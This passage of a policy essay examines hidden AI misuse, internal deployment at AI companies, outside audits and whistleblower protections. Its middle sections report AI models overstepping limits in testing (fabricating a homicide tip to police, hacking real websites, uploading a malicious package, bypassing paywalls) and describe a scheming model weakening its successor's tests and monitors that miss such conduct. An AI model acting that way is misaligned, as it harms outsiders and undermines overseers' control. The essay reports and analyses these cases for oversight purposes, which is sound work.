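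This doesn't excuse every answer. ChatGPT also helped with an undisguised request for a covert network of microphones in an apartment building, where the word "covert" should have raised some suspicion. In a few other cases, it refused and then supplied code for a narrower but still harmful version of the task. Two standard automated graders scored those answers as harmless. A company that judges its safeguards by counting refusals could also miss the harm in such answers.

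Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error rather than drawing them from actual requests, so the 60 per cent figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Only one person scored the answers, although the scores from two AI judges matched that person's between 84.5 and 95.5 per cent of the time. The website did not show which version of the model answered, so other researchers will struggle to repeat the test. Hussain also did not compare the answers with what a web search would have found, and accepts that much of the information was probably already available in scattered form.

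The study also tested only the model's answers, so OpenAI may have flagged some of the prompts without Hussain knowing. But each prompt came from a new session without an account, so investigators would have had little history to connect the prompts.

### An experiment on covert persuasion

The effect of most hidden misuse is hard to measure because nobody can compare the victims with similar people who were spared. Persuasion is an exception because researchers can carry out the misuse themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one conversation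 in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The experiment doesn't show that persuasion fails when it is hidden, because it didn't isolate the effect of concealment. The open conversation was devoted to persuasion, while the secret persuader had to wait for the subject to come up, which might have happened rarely with someone who mostly wanted recipes. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may have had less time to fade. To measure the effect of concealment alone, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments in the same quantity and tell only one group what the chatbot was doing.

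The result does show that the need for secrecy limits a persuader. A chatbot that keeps steering the conversation towards tax policy will make people suspicious, so it has to let most opportunities pass. Secrecy doesn't limit someone who reads other people's messages in this way, because the messages reveal just as much, and probably more, when their writers don't know they are being read. The result is therefore little help in judging how harmful secret searches or decryption can be.

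The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is reasonable, though a small effect could still matter in a close vote. If 25 million voters opposed a policy, all of them used a popular chatbot as much as the participants did, and it shifted 1 per cent of them, 250,000 people would change sides, and none of them could trace the change to its cause. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, despite its strong results in them, though a successful covert campaign would leave little evidence.

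The company that provides a model might be able to detect a chatbot built on it that has been told to argue secretly against users' views. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model normally sends its instructions along with the users' messages, so the order would pass through the provider's servers. If the provider itself gave the order, only its own staff could see it.

### What monitoring misses

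None of this monitoring works when the model runs on the misuser's own computer. When OpenAI banned the "Peer Review" operators, they lost its models' help with proofreading and debugging, but they could keep running their tool on Llama. The Chinese law enforcement user's reports likewise mentioned local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. The safeguards built into such models offer little protection. Clifford cites a study in which researchers removed them from several versions of Llama for under $200. Better monitoring by the big providers may push careful misusers towards these models, while careless ones stay and get caught.

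Users can also move from one provider to another. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI then linked to a group it had banned the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back over earlier ones to see how they fit together. That would seriously hamper them in a case like the espionage campaign, where each task looked harmless alone.

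The published reports cover only misuse that a company caught and chose to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included commercial spyware vendors, and some had built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Anthropic warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI likewise calls its findings about Chinese government users a "limited snapshot". Readers therefore can't tell whether a rise in reported surveillance cases reflects more misuse or better detection.

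Outside testers could help by planting fake misuse. Suppose they ran 100 simulated operations through ordinary accounts and the company caught 30 of them. If it also caught 60 real operations in the same period, the true number of real ones would be around

60 / 0.3 = 200,

so it would have missed about 140. (All these figures are invented.) The estimate would be too low if real misusers were better at hiding than the testers, as some surely are. But even a rough catch rate would tell the public more than a list of successes.

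### Monitoring as a hidden intrusion

The strongest reason not to simply demand more monitoring is that the monitoring is itself hidden. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and they ordinarily can't tell whether a classifier has flagged a conversation or an employee has read it. Many of the people flagged will be innocent, for the same reason that most alarms in a search for market manipulation are false. An employee or a government with access to the flagged conversations could also use them to pry.

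Companies can reply that they warn users in their privacy policies and that American law lets them monitor their services. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) confirms that the law contains exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the company's own property. But critics often question whether accepting a privacy policy amounts to consent. Software may solve part of the problem. Clifford points out that it can report broad patterns of misuse without any employee reading an individual's conversations, although somebody would still have to read some of a person's conversations to ban them fairly.

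De Mello Barreto considers two legal models for involving the state. Under the first, companies would have to report misuse they find but would not have to look for it. American law already treats child sexual abuse material this way. Appeals courts have upheld that law because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that is free not to search is not searching on the government's behalf. But a company with a duty to report may prefer not to look. It could make looking impossible by moving its models onto users' devices or by using encryption that lets a model process text the company cannot read.

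The second model follows the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report those above a certain size. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get at the records. Conversations with a chatbot reveal far more than bank statements do, so courts might now demand stronger protection, as they did for phone location records in 2018. De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards:

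- Software would scan only for specified signs of catastrophic misuse, such as work on biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, and would delete what they had collected after a set period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use the material to pursue lesser offences.
- An independent board would check that the scanning did not expand, and users could sue over improper access.

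These rules would protect most users well, mainly because they cover so little. Scans for signs of biological weapons would miss a sales pitch for software that tracks protesters or a design for 500 cameras. If the list of forbidden signs included surveillance, the scans would also flag airport engineers, journalists who investigate spyware, and researchers like Hussain. It makes more sense to keep compulsory scanning narrow and to regulate the wider monitoring that companies already do by choice. The law could require a company to log each time an employee opens a user's conversation, with a reason, and to let an outside auditor check the log, much as Justice Department lawyers check the FBI's searches.

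The right to sue would be useless unless the law also made companies tell users afterwards that somebody had read their conversations, with a delay if an investigation was still under way.

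## AI used inside the companies that build it

AI companies monitor how customers use their models, but their own employees use the models too, often before customers can and sometimes with fewer safeguards. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model within its own company, whether or not it ever releases the model. If someone at the company misused an unreleased model, the company would hold all the records, and outsiders might not know the model existed.

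### Why staff get the strongest models first

As soon as a new model works, its developer's staff can use it to write code, run experiments and help design its successor, while other teams in the company are still deciding whether it is safe to sell. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks when staff got access to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, separately from its release.

Some models never reach customers. Serving the public takes chips that researchers want for experiments, and rivals can study a released model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a stronger incentive to withhold a model. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies, so the first company to automate their work could keep extending its lead, and might then prefer to keep its best model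 to itself.

Checks tied to a model's release come too late to cover its earlier use inside the company. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before deployment, according to *USA*, a parliamentary question and a minister's answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026). By then employees may have been using a model for months. The institute also needs the companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

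Anthropic has since added an earlier check. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It also postponed the next model's pre-training, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of text, from November to January. The 14-day wait does cover internal use, but Anthropic imposed it on itself and can drop it, and no rival has to adopt one.

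### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. One is losing control of a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company that hasn't noticed the scheming might use the model for AI research, or even for safety research. The model would gain access to code and computing power and could, for instance, weaken the tests its successor has to pass, which would make each new generation harder to check.

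The other danger is that a company could secretly build up power. If its AI research speeds up sharply, it could gain economic and political strength before governments notice, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. This is closer to misuse because people could direct it. However, the report excludes most forms of misuse, such as an executive using an internal model to spy on critics.

Both scenarios are forecasts. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about internal use, and that no public evidence shows whether companies scrutinise it less closely than releases.

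The report looks to other industries for ideas about regulation, above all those that handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and new pesticides. Rules in these industries apply well before a product goes on sale. For example, an American laboratory must register before it can keep anthrax, and the FBI screens the people who handle it. The report finds three recurring kinds of rule: assessing and reducing risks early, giving safety information to selected outsiders, and limiting who may use the material inside the organisation.

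The comparison with anthrax is imperfect because a laboratory knows that anthrax is dangerous before handling it, while a developer has to discover what a new model can do. Much of an AI company's staff may also use its best model every day, whereas few people need to handle anthrax. Still, the anthrax rules show that governments can regulate what a company does on its own premises.

The report makes five recommendations:

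- Companies would test models for scheming before internal use and put controls on any that might scheme.
- Written policies would set out who may use which internal model, and for what.
- A dedicated team would monitor internal use, and a board would oversee the main decisions about it.
- Companies would describe the model's abilities and safeguards to cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal use begins.
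- Companies and governments would prepare joint emergency plans.

These measures would work best against a scheming model or a rogue employee. They are weaker against the company's leaders, who could overrule the team or change the policy. The main exception is informing a government agency, because the agency would know the model existed and could ask what the company was doing with it.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

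On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one test it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

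An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip dated 18 July. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The public found out 83 days after the tip. Anthropic also disclosed that models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to access data offered only for a fee.

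More serious incidents had become public in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The models attacked real systems, although their instructions described a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking used in released products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

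The false description of the test doesn't fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm and attacked anyway. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their exercises and never tried to hide what they had done.

None of this was misuse, because nobody at Anthropic wanted to deceive the police or hack those companies. It was closer to the carelessness behind the NSA's alert list. But a malicious employee could have told a model to send the police the same tip, word for word, and only Anthropic's records could show whether the instruction came from a person. Anthropic has not always considered such misuse in its risk reports. In the introduction to its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by models, the company stated that it had excluded threats in which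 people's harmful intentions play a central role.

The police had no way to trace the tip to an AI test. Anthropic had a record of the test but did not spot the problem in time. The cause of the delay was therefore different from the problem with the FBI's unlogged searches, where the auditors had no record to read.

Nobody could read 481 million transcripts by hand, though, so the company searches them with software, which finds only what staff set it to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one search in which automated monitors looked for models that had escaped a closed test environment or used a mistake in its setup. That search could easily have missed the false tip, because this test deliberately gave the model access to live websites.

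Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By the time of the October disclosure, the company had also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Turning off access removes the danger to outsiders while it lasts, but it makes the tests less realistic and would not stop an employee from misusing a model in ordinary work.

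### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A month later METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a much closer look at the company. It had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research gives overseers less time to react, even though it is not misuse. If staff use a model for two months before release and the pace of progress has doubled, the company advances as far in those two months as it used to in four.

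METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

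Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

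Unreleased models make it hard to argue that AI progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. Outsiders who judge a company by its releases may therefore miss an acceleration that its staff can see.

METR put AI's share of the acceleration at perhaps 80 per cent, with considerable uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much work AI would have to be doing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. If the growth in computing power for training stays the same, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing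 power for experiments matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(work × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The similarity between the two figures is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

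### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of the study let the company remove any non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether a finding depended on the removed material. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

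METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

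The wording mattered because a doubling of progress is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

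This was a disagreement over a close estimate, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of lying. But readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was. The NSA misled the FISA Court far more seriously when its reports wrongly described the alert list. In both cases, the error surfaced once outsiders could compare an official description with internal information.

### What an outside audit involves

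The simplest outside check is to test a model, usually by trying to make it do something dangerous. This can reveal what the model is capable of, but not what employees use it for. Testing a version with all its safeguards may also show little about the version employees use.

Reviewers can go further by checking a company's arguments against its internal evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, in which it argued that the risk of sabotage was very low in both internal and external use. METR (2026) also had an unredacted report when it reviewed the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Reviewers with access to evidence may still disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a February report by Anthropic on automated research did not adequately support its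 conclusion. Among other flaws, a staff survey used in the report had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

Interviews help auditors interpret the records and decide what else to request. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. An auditor who interviewed only one of them could have misidentified the cause.

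METR's November study was about the pace of research and was not designed to find deliberate misuse inside a company. Auditors looking for such misuse would want a log of who used each internal model, who could switch off its safeguards, and who could edit the log. They could plant fake misuses, as outside testers could among a company's customers. They could also compare the log with the computing power consumed. Heavy use that appeared in only one of the two would need an explanation.

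In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period, at the lowest level, to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, at the highest. Outsiders had unusually deep access in METR's study, but the study fell well short of the highest level because Anthropic could refuse requests.

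METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor that depends on invitations still has a reason not to offend the company. Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires an audit and a public body inspects the auditors' work. AI companies could follow a similar model, though the auditor would be more independent if a regulator chose it. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, which is a good start, but Anthropic controlled the evidence. An auditor would also need a legal right to see the company's records and to publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

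### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of how they assessed those internal risks, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

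SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and models deceiving their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. On the published facts, neither the false tip nor the July hacking would qualify, since nobody was hurt and the models hid nothing. Developers would also not have to report an executive who used an internal model to read employees' messages. The law requires no outside audit, but it protects employees who report certain dangers.

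New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. This would help once a company recognised a reportable incident, but it would not have shortened the weeks before anyone noticed the false tip.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks during development as well as at release, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. However, the act's main duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.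 A research model that never leaves the company could therefore be excluded, even if the company used it to help build every model it sold.

British politicians are asking whether voluntary promises are enough. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether it was considering new laws. American politicians are also debating stronger powers, including one to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems on safety grounds. Officials could use such a power on a model that a company is using internally before release, but they would first need to know about the model.

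### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for keeping some of METR's evidence secret. If a document explains how to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing it could help every competitor do the same, including those that take fewer precautions. The information is also worth a lot of money. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on these grounds to give the unredacted report to a House of Commons committee. White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

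The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that the danger of publication was no reason to refuse a confidential copy. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, also said that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for the report by 11 December. Mowshowitz would accept a redacted report if the alternative were no report, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

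Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's reasons apply to rivals, not to a committee of Parliament. A confidential copy could still leak, and politicians might struggle to interpret evidence that divided METR's own staff. They would also be unable to tell voters what they had learned, like the American legislators who knew about the NSA's phone records. A second group of experts could reduce these problems by reading the full evidence under a duty of secrecy and publishing only whether they agreed with METR. Anthropic accepted something similar in November, when it gave its lattice results to outside cryptographers before publication.

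## Whistleblowing at AI companies

Anthropic could keep METR's full findings from a parliamentary committee, but not from the employees who had supplied the evidence. If a company misuses a model that outsiders have never seen, its staff may be the only people able to report the misuse. Whether they do depends partly on what they could lose, and in 2024 the public learned how much OpenAI's employees could lose by speaking out.

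### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox described an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the vested equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

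The ban on mentioning the agreement helped keep it secret, because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who left later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. This left him free to talk but put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox then obtained exit documents and reported that two former employees had been given seven days to decide whether to sign.

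Sam Altman apologised the day after the first story. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, according to a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The blog post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that anyone still bound by the ban could not say so.

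The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Public critics usually give their names, so in Becker's terms their chance of being caught was close to 1, and the penalty was much or most of their savings. Someone secretly misusing a model inside the company would be much less likely to be caught.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported a further complaint, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's older agreements required staff to give up any reward for reporting to the government and to get the company's consent before giving regulators confidential information. SEC rules forbid companies to impede such reports. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make them.

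### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to tolerate public warnings where no adequate way to raise concerns existed.

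An engineer might learn that an executive is using an unreleased model to compile profiles of the company's critics from data bought from brokers. Buying and analysing the data may both be legal. Most American states would give the engineer little protection for reporting it, because their laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. New York is an exception because it also protects some reports of danger to public health or safety. In September 2026 its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). But secretly profiling critics does not obviously endanger public health or safety, so even New York's law may not cover reports of this hidden harm to privacy.

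### What three sets of rules would protect

California, the European Union and the US Congress have each tried to fill the gap. The California column below is based on the Labor Code text published by Counsel Stack, and the last column is based on the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
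|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection since 2 August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who is covered | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People connected to a provider through work, including employees, contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's duties | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
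| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, or colleagues who can act |
| Remedy for retaliation | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

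SB 53 covers the fewest people. Legislators removed contractors from its protections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that the final wording left out many jobs. An engineer who maintains servers, for example, might notice an executive's odd requests but might not be covered, because assessing risk is not part of the job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the boundary of coverage as unclear. California's older labour law protects employees generally if they report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, so SB 53's narrow definition matters most for dangers that are legal.

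The law bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, which would rule out part of OpenAI's old agreement. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the whistleblower every month and report to its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any who are accused of wrongdoing. That exception is sensible, but an accused chief executive may well learn of the report from a colleague.

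The EU's AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. It takes anonymous reports in any official EU language (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Members of the public who complain through a separate form must identify themselves, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains. Anonymity was especially important for whistleblowers at first because legal protection against retaliation did not begin until August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) noted.

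The AI Office will also consider reports about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, even if those activities break no law, according to a guide by the campaign group AIWI. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, so this is probably the best of the three routes for the engineer who found the profiles. But people whose reports the office considers are not guaranteed legal protection. The directive also excludes some national security matters, and it may give little protection to someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

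The American bill would close much of the gap over dangers that break no law. Its "substantial and specific danger" test comes from a law that has protected federal employees for decades. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to its requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence.

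Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It doesn't protect people who go to the press after other routes fail. It may not cover researchers at outside evaluators such as METR, who can see a developer's evidence without working for the developer. It also leaves unclear whether an employee could recover unvested equity, which can be a large part of a senior researcher's pay. Twice the salary for the months out of work could be worth far less than the lost equity.

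The Senate referred the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action since. In June 2026 its Republican sponsor Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which some senators also hoped to use to renew Section 702. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only been approved in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). American AI workers therefore still had no federal whistleblower law specific to them.

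### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. All three dispute this. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face hack. He said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

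The other two gave different accounts. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had worked on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people, said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Both accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. It also points out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

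The timing looks bad, but OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Whistleblower law might not settle the matter either, because METR is neither a regulator nor part of OpenAI, and neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists outside evaluators among those an employee may report to. A company could welcome an evaluator in public and then punish staff for being too frank with it. The simplest remedy would be to add approved evaluators to the list.

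Retaliation is hard to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove the real reason. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise. This would help honest whistleblowers, though an employee who expected to lose their job could also file a report to gain this protection.

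### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to limit what staff can disclose. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work, and details of an unrepaired security flaw could help a thief steal the model. Leaks can also harm safety work, because executives who expect every email to leak will discuss risks by telephone, leaving fewer written records for later investigators. The LIBOR cases, for example, depended on requests that traders had put in writing.

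Insiders can also be wrong. Suppose an employee notices that a colleague has opened forty users' private conversations in a week. The colleague may be prying, or may be investigating a network of accounts that a classifier flagged. If the employee posts the colleague's name online and the accusation is wrong, many people who saw it may never see a correction. A regulator or an internal investigator could check the case records first. Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who make honest mistakes. This protection is necessary because few employees know all the facts, but it makes the choice of who receives a report more important.

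The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not explicitly cover reports of legal dangers, the same gap that the open letter raised. The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company might argue that disclosing trade secrets about a legal danger was not lawful. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to everything the bill lets people report.

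### Evidence from financial whistleblowers

Research on fraud gives some idea of how much insiders contribute. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17 per cent of detections, auditors for 10 per cent and the SEC for 7 per cent. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also found more than the SEC did.

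Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The economists found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

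The comparison is only suggestive, because health care differs from other industries in more ways than its rewards. The sample also includes only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same economists, estimates that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. Employees' share of the known cases is therefore little evidence of how often employees stay silent.

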